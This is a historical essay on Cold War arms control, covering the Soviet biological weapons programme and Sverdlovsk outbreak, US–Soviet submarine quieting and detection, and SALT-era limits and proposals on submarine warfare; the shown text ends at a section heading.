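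Much of the Soviet programme operated under civilian cover. Biopreparat, founded in the early 1970s, presented itself as part of the pharmaceutical and microbiology industry but reported to a military directorate. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, later estimated that it employed about 30,000 people and the whole programme about 60,000. Biopreparat also did ordinary civilian work, so these totals probably include many people who never worked on weapons. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities across Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. At least seven or eight were production plants intended to start work only if a major war seemed close. It was hard to tell from satellite photographs what the buildings were for.

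*The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists summary of the 2012 book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, describes American intelligence on the Soviet programme as thin before 1972, meagre and often of doubtful value in the 1970s, and only a little better in the 1980s.

It is still unclear what the Soviet Union would have done with the weapons. Its delivery systems could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska, so Leitenberg infers that the targets would have been in Europe and China. Many of the scientists interviewed thought the main target was China, but none of them had seen war plans.

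### Whether American deception encouraged it

From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they also used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. Leitenberg writes that the National Security Council and the CIA learned of these messages only in early 1971, and that the messages had stopped by the middle of that year. Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet general working for American intelligence, was one of the suspected channels. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether the deception had been too clever.

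The claim is plausible because the Central Committee approved the expansion within months of the last messages. The KGB, the Soviet security service, also told scientists in the programme that the Americans were still making biological weapons. The blog post *mysteries of the soviet biological weapons program* (2012) argues that Soviet officials believed this mainly because they would have cheated in the same position, and that the deception encouraged them. In their 2012 book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the operation "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing belief.

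Two years later, after interviewing former Politburo staff, diplomats and senior scientists, Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He notes that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception. This is weak evidence, because officials wrote the papers at least 14 years after the decision.

The programme's supporters had their own reasons to expand it. Ovchinnikov wanted to rebuild Soviet biology, and Smirnov wanted to save a programme that was already four decades old. Both could find American threats to cite without a double agent. Soviet military intelligence routinely exaggerated American capabilities to win funds for weapons. Soviet officers read speculative articles in American military journals and tended to assume that anything printed there had official approval. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of the intelligence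 services had enough raw information to know that the American programme had ended. The false messages may have helped Smirnov in an argument with sceptical generals, but he and Ovchinnikov would probably have pressed for the expansion anyway.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. At least 68 people died, according to the National Security Archive, an American institute that publishes declassified documents. A military biological facility stood just upwind of the neighbourhood where people fell ill (Hoffman, 2010, *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*). Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

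The United States asked for an explanation in 1980 under the Convention's consultation article and received the same answer. It had no right to send inspectors. It did not complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation.

In May 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, said that military work had caused the outbreak. He had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk when it happened. Meselson, who had found the meat explanation plausible in the 1980s, took a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. The KGB had confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists had kept tissue samples, which indicated that victims had inhaled the bacteria. The team used lists of the dead, gravestones and interviews with survivors and relatives to establish where the victims had been during the day in early April.

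Matthew Meselson and his colleagues mapped where the victims of the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak had lived and worked. Most of these places fell within a narrow strip that ran from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died in villages further along the same line. Weather records showed the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill. An airborne release from the facility would explain this pattern better than contaminated meat, the official Soviet explanation, which would not have produced it. The team published its results in the journal *Science* in November 1994, more than fifteen years after the outbreak. They could do the work only because the new Russian government let them in.

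### Defectors and denials

Western governments learned the scale of the programme from people who had worked in it. In 1975 Vladimir Pasechnik accepted an offer to run his own institute in Leningrad, an unusual honour for a scientist of 38, according to The Spectator (1993). The institute was part of the Biopreparat network. In October 1989 he defected to Britain and described the network to the British, who passed the information to Washington.

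Hoffman obtained papers kept by Vitaly Katayev, a member of the Central Committee's staff, that record how Soviet officials reacted. In January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested telling Western governments that the Sverdlovsk outbreak was under investigation, and exchanging some information with the United States. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that an exchange would contradict the Soviet claim never to have had biological weapons. The foreign ministry backed down the next day. Katayev and a colleague then complained that the diplomat responsible had sent the proposal to 15 people when he had no right to disclose the subject.

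On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a misleading history of the programme. That summer Zaikov's office hosted the meetings at which the foreign minister's reply to the Americans was drafted. The reply included the sentence "We have no biological weapons".

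Hoffman considers Gorbachev's role before the Zaikov letter unclear. Leitenberg is certain that Gorbachev knew the programme was illegal and repeatedly denied it. He notes that as early as November 1986 the Politburo discussed destroying the stockpile while keeping the rest of the programme. American and British leaders, ministers and ambassadors raised the matter privately as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, when they also wanted Gorbachev's cooperation over the reunification of Germany.

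The protests led to visits. British and American experts toured Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious. In December a Soviet team that included Alibek visited former weapons sites in the United States. Alibek later wrote that the visit convinced him the American programme had ended, although his superiors expected the team to report the opposite. He emigrated to the United States the following year.

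### The trilateral visits

Yeltsin became leader of an independent Russia at the end of 1991. Under American pressure he admitted in early 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme, and in April he banned further work. He promised to dismiss the officials who had run the programme, but they kept their posts, and more defectors reported that it was continuing. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Trilateral Statement, which went much further than the Convention.

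The trilateral statement of September 1992 allowed Russia, on one side, and the United States and Britain, on the other, to visit each other's non-military biological sites at any time, with protection for commercial secrets. Visits to military sites were to follow once the three governments had agreed on rules. American and British teams visited Russian civilian sites in 1993 and early 1994, and Russian teams in return visited sites in the United States and Britain, including pharmaceutical plants.

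The three governments never agreed on the rules for military sites. Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators, who he says caused the talks to fail between 1993 and 1996, and Yeltsin, who lost interest despite appeals from President Clinton. Russia's demand for equal access also put pressure on Western governments, which had to ask private drug companies to admit a foreign team. But the companies' trade secrets do not explain why Russia kept its military institutes closed. Outsiders could not tell without going in whether those institutes were hiding an illegal programme or legitimate defensive research.

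Western funding achieved more than the Trilateral Statement. The United States and the European Union paid to convert former Biopreparat and agriculture ministry facilities to civilian work, and project managers had to go inside them. According to Leitenberg, this gave the managers reasonable assurance that the work there was now legitimate. The three main defence ministry institutes took no part and remained closed to outsiders. After Vladimir Putin became acting president at the end of 1999, Russia withdrew Yeltsin's admission and again said that Soviet research had been purely defensive.

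### Whether the treaty helped or harmed

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that no treaty might have been better than one with such poor compliance. The Soviet Union could point to its signature as evidence of good faith, and Zilinskas notes that few people understood the treaty's weaknesses until the programme became known. Without the Convention, Western governments might have watched Soviet biology more closely and spent more on defences.

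It is harder to show that the treaty caused this harm. American intelligence on the programme was limited both before and after 1972. Nixon had ended the American programme more than two years before the signing, so the treaty did not lead the United States to disarm. In Moscow, supporters of the expansion had won approval for it before anyone signed the treaty.

The treaty also made the weapons less useful to the Soviet Union, which could not use them to threaten anyone and had to hide them even from many of its own planners. Zilinskas points to a two-volume American study based on interviews with senior Soviet strategists, in which the word "biological" never appears. Without the Convention, the programme Pasechnik revealed would have been legal. Britain and the United States could demand that Gorbachev and Yeltsin close it because the Soviet Union had promised not to have one.

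*The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), a series of reports from the latest talks on strengthening the treaty, is more favourable. It notes that biological weapons spread less widely than many commentators had feared, and gives the Convention a major part of the credit.

Estimates of the number of programmes support the first half of that claim better than the second. American officials put the number of countries with biological weapons programmes at four around the time of the signing and about ten by 1989. In recent years the State Department has judged that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes and has raised doubts about several other countries. These figures are rough because they include suspected as well as confirmed programmes, and the standard of proof has varied.

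The number of states with biological weapons programmes apparently rose for more than a decade after the Convention took effect in 1975, which suggests that the Convention was not the main influence. South Africa began a secret programme in the 1980s although it was already a member. Iraq built weapons after signing but before ratifying. Political upheaval explains much of the later decline. Iraq lost a war in 1991 and had to admit United Nations inspectors, and South Africa closed its programme as apartheid ended.

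Most governments never tried to acquire biological weapons, and many had reasons unrelated to the treaty. The weapons are difficult to make reliable enough for military use, and a state seeking to deter a powerful enemy might prefer nuclear or chemical weapons. The treaty probably mattered most to governments with only a mild interest in biological weapons, since it gave them a way to renounce the weapons publicly and made it embarrassing to change their minds. More than 180 states have now joined, and none openly claims to possess biological weapons.

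## Submarine quieting and the attempt to withhold it, 1960 to 1991

For most of the 1960s and 1970s, the United States could follow Soviet missile submarines by their noise, sometimes for an entire patrol. The two governments never agreed to limit quieting or listening devices. Washington kept its listening methods secret so that Moscow would not see the need for quieter submarines, and Western governments refused to sell the Soviet Union machines that could cut quieter propellers. By the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had learned the secret and obtained the machines.

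### Listening for a submarine

Light and radar do not travel far through seawater, but sound does, and a nuclear submarine makes noise constantly. Pumps push coolant through the reactor, and gears and generators turn whenever the boat is under way. Each rotating machine hums at a steady pitch, called a tonal. The propeller adds low tonals at the rate its blades turn. At higher speeds it also cavitates, forming bubbles that collapse around the blades. Cavitation and the flow of water over the hull produce broadband noise, which is spread over many frequencies.

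Passive sonar listens with underwater microphones and sends out no pulse, so it does not alert the target. It has to pick out the submarine from the noise of waves, ships and marine animals. Cote (2003), in *The Third Battle*, a history of American anti-submarine warfare, describes two ways to do this. A long row of microphones can favour sound from one direction and suppress the rest. A processor can also split the sound into narrow frequency bands and average each over time. The background noise evens out, but a band containing one of the submarine's tonals stays slightly louder, even when the submarine is too faint for an ordinary sonar to detect.

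The US Navy combined these methods in its Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), which used seabed arrays 1,000 feet long, connected by cable to stations ashore. It installed the first test array in the Bahamas in 1951. The arrays lay in the deep sound channel, a layer where changes in temperature and pressure bend sound back towards its middle, so it travels far with little loss. In July 1962 an array off Barbados detected a Soviet nuclear submarine passing through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, more than 6,000 kilometres away.

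Such a detection gave only a rough, often very large area for aircraft or submarines to search. Many contacts turned out to be merchant ships or whales. The system also had gaps in coverage. Five Soviet submarines left for the Caribbean in early October 1962, and Cote writes that the Americans found none of them until the submarines met the ships enforcing the quarantine of Cuba.

Engineers measure noise in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which a cut of 20 decibels leaves one hundredth of the power. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, its intensity falls with the square of the distance. Suppose a sonar can just hear a boat that radiates power P at distance r. It will hear a boat 20 decibels quieter at the distance r′ where the intensity is the same:

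P / 4πr² = (P/100) / 4πr′²

If quieting cuts a sonar's detection range to a tenth, the area it covers shrinks to a hundredth, because area depends on the square of the range. A navy would then need ten times as many sonars to monitor a line across a strait, and a hundred times as many to watch an open sea.

In a layer such as the deep sound channel, sound spreads mostly horizontally, so its intensity is roughly inversely proportional to distance. The same quieting therefore reduces the listener's detection range even more, as this example shows for a sonar with an initial range of 100 kilometres.

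| Noise reduction (decibels) | Range, spreading in all directions | Area covered | Range, spreading within a layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 km | 31,400 km² | 100 km |
| 6 | 50 km | 7,900 km² | 25 km |
| 10 | 32 km | 3,100 km² | 10 km |
| 20 | 10 km | 314 km² | 1 km |

The figures leave out the sound that water and seabed absorb, which would make the fall less steep. They are also based on a listener whose hearing stays the same, but a submarine that becomes quieter can also hear better because its own noise no longer masks what it is listening for.

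### The American lead

The US Navy learned how loud nuclear submarines were by listening to its own. In 1961 SOSUS arrays on the American east coast tracked the USS *George Washington*, an early missile submarine, across the Atlantic. Designers then tried to build boats that SOSUS could not detect, and gave up several knots of speed to do it. They isolated machinery from the hull and worked to quiet every pump and pipe. When the USS *Gurnard* proved unexpectedly noisy, the Navy found many small imperfections, rather than a single fault, in parts from suppliers that the shipyard had not checked closely enough.

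Robert Morse, the Navy's assistant secretary for research and development, said in 1965 that there was "no real magic" in the technology and that the Soviet Union could take the same steps. The American lead therefore depended on the Soviet Navy not taking them, and it had less reason to do so while it did not know how easily others could hear its submarines. To keep the Soviets from finding out, American forces used only passive sonar when they followed up a SOSUS contact, and crews often practised on friendly submarines or on diesel trawlers, which sound much like a diesel submarine recharging its batteries.

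Cote calls the period from 1960 to 1980 the Navy's "happy time". The Soviet Yankee class of missile submarine, first deployed in the late 1960s, had to cross the SOSUS barriers to bring its missiles within range of the United States. An American attack submarine could wait at the barrier and follow it closely. If the American submarine lost the Soviet boat, SOSUS and patrol aircraft could often find it again. Trailing this closely risked collisions, and *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green 2015) reports at least three in 1970 alone.

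### What Walker sold

John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, went to the Soviet embassy in Washington in late 1967 and offered to sell the keys to American naval ciphers. He later recruited a friend, his brother and his son. The FBI arrested him in May 1985, after his former wife reported him. With the ring's material, Moscow could read American naval messages for much of the period between 1967 and 1985, and according to Cote, the Soviet Navy learned from it how vulnerable its own missile submarines were.

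From 1973 the new Soviet Delta-class submarines carried missiles with ranges of about 3,500 to nearly 5,000 miles, enough to reach the United States from the Barents Sea. The submarines no longer had to cross the barriers, and Soviet ships, aircraft and attack submarines could protect them in defended home waters known as bastions. A worldwide Soviet naval exercise in 1975 still emphasised operations in distant seas, but later exercises concentrated on guarding missile submarines. American naval analysts could not explain the shift until they learned of Walker's spying. Green and Long write that the United States took years to recover some of its ability to track the submarines.

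Walker's material better explains how the Soviet Navy used its Delta submarines than why they had longer-range missiles. In his interview with International Security, Long credits Walker with both the missiles and the new patrol areas, but he probably overstates Walker's influence on the missiles. Soviet designers had begun work on the Delta's missile in the mid-1960s, and the submarine entered service only about six years after Walker's first sale.

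The information Walker sold did not make Soviet submarines quiet. American engineers had staked their reputations on a forecast that the Delta boats of 1976, built nearly a decade after he started selling, would show a serious quieting effort, and they were wrong. Soviet ignorance can therefore explain only part of the American lead. Cote points to the shipyards, which belonged to powerful ministries outside the navy's control and had to pay for stricter quality control. Soviet leaders also preferred to spend on land-based nuclear missiles.

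Soviet publications showed little alarm. McConnell, in *A Possible Change in Soviet Views on the Prospects for Anti-Submarine Warfare*, found that from the early 1970s Soviet writers stressed how well submarines could hide and expected hunting them to keep getting less cost-effective. Their tone seemed to change only in the summer of 1982. These writers may not have known what Walker had revealed, or may have had orders not to show that they knew.

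### The Soviet boats go quiet

The Victor III attack submarine, first deployed in 1978, was the first Soviet boat quiet enough to surprise the US Navy. Admiral James Watkins, the chief of naval operations, admitted to Congress that the Navy had misjudged the submarine's noise. The Akula class followed in the mid-1980s.

Navies keep their decibel figures secret, so most published comparisons only rank submarines. The descriptions below come from Cote, who relied on American testimony, declassified reports and interviews. The dates are approximate, and the Soviet side of the comparison is missing.

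| Soviet submarines | First deployed | How well American forces could hear them |
|---|---|---|
| November, Hotel, Echo | From 1958 | Seabed arrays could detect them across an ocean in good conditions; the best submarine sonar reached over 100 miles |
| Charlie, Victor, Yankee | From 1968 | Still easy to follow; by some measures the American advantage had grown by the early 1970s |
| Delta | From 1973 | Louder than forecast, but patrolled in shallow waters that shortened detection ranges |
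| Victor III | 1978 | Quieter than expected; long arrays towed behind ships or submarines could still pick up low propeller tonals |
| Akula | Mid-1980s | Able to elude SOSUS; broadband noise close or equal to that of older American attack submarines |

The Akula was still louder than the newest American boats, and most of the Soviet fleet was even louder. But a few quiet boats caused a great deal of trouble. Some Akulas patrolled within missile range of the United States, carrying nuclear cruise missiles that early-warning systems could not reliably detect. One participant in the searches recalled that it took "the entire Navy" to find and track a single boat.

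### Machine tools from Japan and Norway

The West also restricted exports, a forerunner of today's controls on advanced computer chips. In 1949 the United States and its allies had set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in Paris. Its members agreed on lists of goods that none of them would sell to communist countries without the others' consent. CoCom was not based on a treaty and could not punish anyone. Each government licensed its own companies and prosecuted its own offenders.

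The lists covered machine tools that could move a cutter along many axes at once. These tools can carve large propeller blades with a pronounced backward sweep, or skew. The water behind a submarine's hull has slow patches, and a straight blade hits each one along its whole length at once, which produces a pulse. A skewed blade enters the patch gradually, so the pulse is weaker and the resulting tone is quieter.

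From late 1982 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, delivered four nine-axis milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad under a contract worth about $17 million. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms manufacturer, supplied the computer controls. The export papers described a simpler machine that the rules allowed. An employee of the trading company that helped arrange the sale informed CoCom at the end of 1985, but Japanese officials at first accepted the exporters' denials, and the sale became public only in 1987.

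Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and in 1988 a Japanese court fined it 2 million yen, then about $16,000, and gave two employees suspended prison sentences. The US Congress went further that year, banning imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company and barring federal agencies from buying from the parent companies, both for three years. The court's fine was about a thousandth of the value of the contract, so a company weighing a similar sale would have had more reason to fear losing the American market than being fined.

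Some members of Congress put the cost of restoring the American lead at tens of billions of dollars. Sceptics replied that the Victor III had gone to sea about four years before the first machine arrived. Norwegian investigators also reported that companies in other Western countries had sold restricted machine tools to the Soviet Union since the 1970s.

Both sides can find support in Watkins's 1984 testimony. He said that towed arrays had worked against the Victor III every time because they picked up low frequencies, including those of the propeller. Cote infers that Soviet engineers had already suppressed the higher tonals from machinery without Toshiba's help, probably by mounting it on isolated rafts as the Americans had done twenty years earlier. The remaining weakness was the propeller, which the new machines could improve. On the Akula, the low tonals no longer stood out above the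 rest of the boat's noise.

The machines therefore probably helped with the last stage of Soviet quieting, but they did not start it. How much they helped is hard to say, because the first Akula went to sea so soon after the deliveries. A firm answer would require noise measurements of similar boats with older and newer propellers.

### When Washington let Moscow see

American secrecy in the 1960s fits Green and Long's rule for concealing capabilities that are unique and easily countered. Long told International Security that the movements of Soviet submarines gave the United States warning of a major war that it could get in few other ways. Officials also expected the Soviet Union to catch up quickly once it understood the problem. By the 1980s, senior admirals were telling Congress about the renewed ability to track Soviet submarines. A former policymaker told Green and Long that these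 disclosures were meant to show the Soviets "the mountain" of American military and industrial strength and persuade them that it was too high to climb.

The public strategy went beyond tracking. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg 2005) describes plans to threaten Soviet missile submarines to put pressure on the Kremlin in a crisis or early in a war. Watkins published the reasoning in 1986. At least three times in the 1980s, the Navy also sent its whole attack submarine force to sea within days. According to Cote, this was partly meant to make Soviet leaders fear that American boats would reach the Barents Sea before Soviet missile submarines had left port.

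Most outside analysts doubted that the plan would work in shallow water against increasingly quiet boats. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, was much more confident. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* quotes him as saying that the Navy could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew exactly where they were. He was describing his own command's peacetime record, which was never tested in war.

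Soviet behaviour is the best evidence that the signals had an effect. The Soviet Navy assigned some of its best attack submarines to guard the bastions, which kept them away from Western shipping. But it began doing this in the 1970s, before the American campaign of openness, and Holmes notes that the navy had long preferred to fight defensively. American openness may have reinforced a decision Moscow had already made.

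Green and Long attribute the openness to American doubts about Soviet industry, an explanation that fits the start of the 1980s better than the end. By 1986 the Akula was at sea, and Admiral Kinnard McKee, the head of the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, expected that eventually "nobody will be able to find a submarine with anything". If the Navy expected to lose its advantage, it had less reason to avoid advertising it. After Walker's arrest, American officials also knew that much of the secret was already out. These reasons are compatible with Green and Long's account, but they make it harder to tell how much the doubts about Soviet industry mattered.

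### Whether new sensors will expose submarines

The Cold War ended before the US Navy could fully counter the Akula. Since then, submarines have generally become harder to hear. Stefanick (2025) observes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that passive detection ranges seem to be shrinking for all submarines despite better sonar, and that nuclear submarines occasionally collide because neither crew has heard the other. Navies rely more on active sonar, which sends out a pulse and listens for the echo. Submarine builders respond with coatings that absorb the pulse.

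Stefanick concludes that American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines will probably stay hidden for the next 20 years. He examines how the defender could disrupt each stage of a hunt, from search and detection to identification and continuous tracking. One reason for his conclusion is that better computing cannot fully make up for a weaker signal. A system set to react to fainter sounds finds more submarines but also raises more false alarms. If a network checks 10,000 patches of sea every hour and wrongly reports a submarine in one check out of 1,000, it will send searchers after ten false contacts an hour, even if there are only three real submarines in the area. Decoys and jamming would add more false contacts.

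The other reason is geographical. Russia and China keep their missile submarines near home, where they can install sensors, mines and underwater drones more easily than a distant attacker can. American missile submarines have tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean to hide in. The United States also had fewer attack submarines to hunt with in 2022, 50 compared with 96 in 1985.

Sanchez (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, which examines whether quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI might expose submarines. In his assessment, only the use of AI to process passive sonar signals improves detection, and he expects that improvement to be gradual. He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades.

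*Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 study from the Australian National University, made the opposite forecast for the 2050s. The two disagree partly because Sanchez assesses technologies already under discussion, while a forecast for the 2050s has to allow for sensors that nobody has yet designed. Sanchez's case is stronger where it rests on the physics of sound than where it depends on how fast AI will improve, because software can extract more from a faint recording but cannot recover a sound that never reached the microphone.

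## What was limited at sea and what was not, 1972 to 1991

In Moscow on 25 May 1972, the heads of the US and Soviet navies signed an agreement on how their ships and aircraft should behave when they met at sea. The next day Nixon and Brezhnev signed another that capped the number of missile submarines and launch tubes, which satellites could count. Neither agreement restricted how quiet a submarine could be, where it could patrol or how the other side could hunt it. Western scholars and Soviet leaders proposed such restrictions over the next two decades, and the United States turned them down. In 1991 the US and Soviet presidents ordered short-range nuclear weapons off their ships without negotiating a treaty.

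### Ceilings on hulls and tubes

The submarine ceilings were part of the Interim Agreement, a five-year freeze on long-range missile launchers negotiated in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Either side could add launch tubes at sea only by dismantling older launchers. The figures below come from an Aerospace Corporation account (2021) and *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American notes defending the agreement.

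| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launch tubes before any replacement | 656 | 740 |
| Maximum launch tubes | 710 | 950 |
| Maximum modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

The United States never used its extra allowance, because it had no new submarine ready to build. The Soviet Union was building eight or nine a year. According to the notes, without a freeze it could have 80 to 85 modern boats within five years. If so, the agreement prevented about 20. That forecast assumed that the shipyards would keep up their pace, and the people who made it wanted to win support for the agreement.

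Even so, the ceiling seems to have constrained the Soviet Navy later. A calculation in *SSBN Survivability* (Hayes 1982), a thesis by an American naval officer, implies a Soviet fleet of 62 missile submarines, exactly the permitted number. As new boats entered service, the Soviet Navy cut the missile compartments out of older ones.

The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* notes that the agreement did not cover warhead numbers, so each side could still add firepower by putting several independently aimed warheads on each missile. The United States did this with its Poseidon missiles while its number of launch tubes stayed at 656.

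### Watching the shipyards

Each side monitored the other's shipyards with its own satellites, without on-site inspections, and both had promised not to hide what the other needed to see. The Space Review's *Hunting Red October* describes satellite photography as the main American method of following Soviet submarine construction. An American attack submarine was often listening nearby when a new Soviet missile submarine first went to sea.

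Most of the important photographs were of Severodvinsk, on the White Sea. Workers there assembled submarines inside covered halls but had to roll each finished hull outside, launch it and fit it out at the quay. The CIA's *Submarine Launch Procedures at Severodvinsk Shipyard 402* used drawings and 12 annotated photographs to explain how the yard floated boats out of one hall. Another CIA report tracked individual Delta III submarines and noted that the yard had finished fitting out the eleventh and rolled out the twelfth.

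Analysts could sometimes identify a submarine before the shipyard had assembled it. The CIA's *Activity at Severodvinsk Shipyard Complex 1 August* reports that in the second half of 1981 they saw deck plates with holes for the missile tubes of the huge Typhoon class, and a tapered hull section between 8 and 10 metres across at its wide end.

The United States had to check that the Soviet Union destroyed old launchers as new ones went to sea. The CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* found that of 67 land-based launchers due for destruction by early October 1976, at least 39 had been fully dismantled. Work on another 20 was essentially complete, but some equipment remained on the sites. The Soviet Union was supposed to start dismantling 56 more that month to offset the launch tubes on submarines then in sea trials.

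The rules left room for argument over when a submarine began to count toward the limit. In the late 1970s the journalist Clarence Robinson alleged in *Soviet Submarines Violate Pact* that the Soviet Union was operating 64 missile submarines, two over the limit, with three more ready to leave the shipyard. Whether or not he was right, a dispute over two submarines shows how closely outsiders could follow the fleet's size. Nobody could have made a similar charge about submarine noise, because the agreement did not limit it and satellites could not measure it.

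The Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, but both governments continued to observe it, along with most of its successor, SALT II, which the US Senate never ratified. In May 1986 the Reagan administration still planned to dismantle submarines as new ones arrived, but the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the United States would exceed the SALT II limits later that year by fitting more bombers with cruise missiles. President Reagan gave cost as one reason for retiring the submarines, so by then the limits probably had little effect on the size of the American submarine fleet.

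### Proposals to restrain submarine hunting

Missile submarines were supposed to make nuclear war less likely, because a country confident that its submarines would survive an attack had no need to fire first. Anti-submarine forces put that survival in doubt. From the early 1970s, several American scientists therefore proposed limits on hunting these submarines, and Hayes assessed each proposal.

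Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, suggested ocean zones where one side's missile submarines could patrol and the other side's anti-submarine forces would stay away. Each side could search its own zone for intruders, so neither would need to inspect the other. In a conventional war, submarines on their way to a zone would reveal their position for safety, either by travelling on the surface or by towing a buoy that broadcast a special signal.

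A zone would also tell an attacker roughly where to aim. Brian McCue, in a thesis that Hayes draws on, asked whether an enemy could simply bombard the whole area with nuclear missiles. He assumed that a one-megaton explosion would destroy any submarine within 3.5 nautical miles, an area of about 38 square nautical miles, and added 35% for overlap and inaccuracy. For a zone of A square nautical miles, the attacker would need

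N = 1.35 × A / 38

megatons. (Strictly, these are equivalent megatons, a measure that allows for the fact that one large bomb devastates less area than several small ones of the same total yield.) The Sea of Okhotsk, north of Japan, covers about 439,000 square nautical miles and would take some 15,600. A projection for 1982 put the entire American arsenal at about 4,300, enough for a zone of roughly 121,000. A large zone would therefore have been safe from bombardment, but a small one might not.

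Garwin also proposed a ban on trailing missile submarines with active sonar. He thought this would be easy to check, since a submarine can hear the sonar pulses of a boat following it. But American submarines trailed by listening silently, so the ban would not have affected them. Soviet crews had poorer listening equipment and quieter targets, and would have needed active sonar. Crews could have checked compliance without revealing anything about their own equipment, but only because the ban did not cover silent listening, the method that worked best.

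Others wanted to cap attack submarines, so that neither navy would have enough to follow every enemy missile boat at once. Satellites could count the submarines, but nobody could agree on a limit. McCue estimated that silently trailing 75 Soviet missile submarines would take 455 American boats, a figure that Hayes considered fanciful. Hayes tried a simpler rule that allowed each side two attack submarines for every enemy missile submarine. The United States had 79 and could have built 45 more. The Soviet Union had 99, including those armed with cruise missiles, and would have had to scrap 33.

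The last of these ideas was a ban on large active sonars fixed to the seabed. Neither country had deployed any, and each would have heard the other's pulses if it broke the ban. Hayes thought even this was risky, because he expected Moscow to use it to start demanding limits on the passive American listening arrays.

### Why the US Navy refused

In March 1982 Brezhnev proposed that both sides withdraw their missile submarines from their wide patrol areas and confine them within agreed limits. The White House replied that the offer was not serious, because American submarines would be easier to find in a smaller area. The Soviet Union would have given up very little, because most of its newer missile submarines already stayed close to home.

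James Tritten, who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, made a fuller case against limits in *Withholding & Attacking SSBNs* (Tritten 1988), after Mikhail Gorbachev revived the idea in a speech at Murmansk in October 1987. He argued that protected zones would require the West to identify the waters where its missile submarines patrolled, which would solve much of the Soviet Navy's search problem. If the West then caught the Soviet Union breaking the rules, it might have to expose a secret sensor or source to prove it, and officials might decide to say nothing. The equipment that found missile submarines also protected convoys, which NATO needed to reinforce Europe across the Atlantic. The Warsaw Pact could fight in Europe without convoys.

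American allies had their own reasons to object. Hayes quotes Johan Jørgen Holst, a Norwegian defence official, who feared that a Soviet zone in the Barents Sea would weaken Norway's role in NATO surveillance and might lead to a Soviet claim on the seabed's oil and gas. Japan, which Washington was pressing to spend more on countering the Soviet fleet, would have found it odd for the United States to accept a Soviet zone nearby.

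Hayes looked for a sanctuary arrangement that the United States could accept. Under what he called half a sanctuary, American antisubmarine forces would stay out of waters such as the Kara Sea, north of Siberia, while American missile submarines continued to patrol the oceans. He wanted a large Soviet concession in return but doubted that Moscow would offer one, because Soviet forces and the ice already protected submarines there.

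NATO was just as firm about other naval limits. Stein, Hilton and colleagues (1992), in *Naval Power and Naval Arms Control During the Cold War*, a study for the Pentagon, sum up its position as a rule that arms control stopped at the water's edge. They think the Soviet Union was trying to gain through negotiation what it could not win at sea. That fairly describes many Soviet proposals and explains why they failed. NATO was better at hunting submarines and had no reason to give up that advantage without getting something of similar value.

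In the RAND study *Within and Beyond Naval Confidence-Building*, Lacy (1991) suggested such a trade, with each side cutting its attack submarines to a common level of 50 or 60. The Soviet Union would have given up more than four boats for every American one, and its missile submarines would have faced about half as many American attack submarines. But the Soviet officials Lacy met in 1990 showed no sign of moving toward such a deal, and he expected both navies to resist it.

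### Soviet submarines as targets

American officials meanwhile gave Moscow little reason to think its missile submarines were safe. *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security* (Perse, 1986) covers 15 years of statements on the subject in congressional hearings and defence reports. The Navy said it would fight Soviet submarines as close to their bases as possible, and that in combat it could not tell missile submarines from attack submarines. In the late 1970s an American admiral told Congress that in a conventional war every enemy submarine would be "fair game".

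In its arms control statement for the 1980 budget year, the Carter administration declared that the United States had a policy of not developing the ability to hunt missile submarines. A year later it ruled out only a disarming first strike, and by the 1983 edition the statement no longer included a denial. In 1986 Admiral Watkins wrote openly that American forces would destroy Soviet missile submarines during a conventional war to shift the nuclear balance.

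Perse looked for statements that implied such attacks and did not try to reconstruct American policy as a whole. His evidence therefore shows what Soviet readers could reasonably have concluded, but not what the war plans contained. Still, he found a lot of it, and he was probably right that Watkins's article did not surprise Soviet readers.

This policy worked against another American aim. During the SALT negotiations the United States hoped the Soviet Union would move more of its missiles to sea, where they were less accurate and threatened American silos less. Hayes cites the political scientist Richard Betts, who thought American skill at submarine hunting made such a move unattractive to Moscow.

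### Whether the Soviet retreat was restraint

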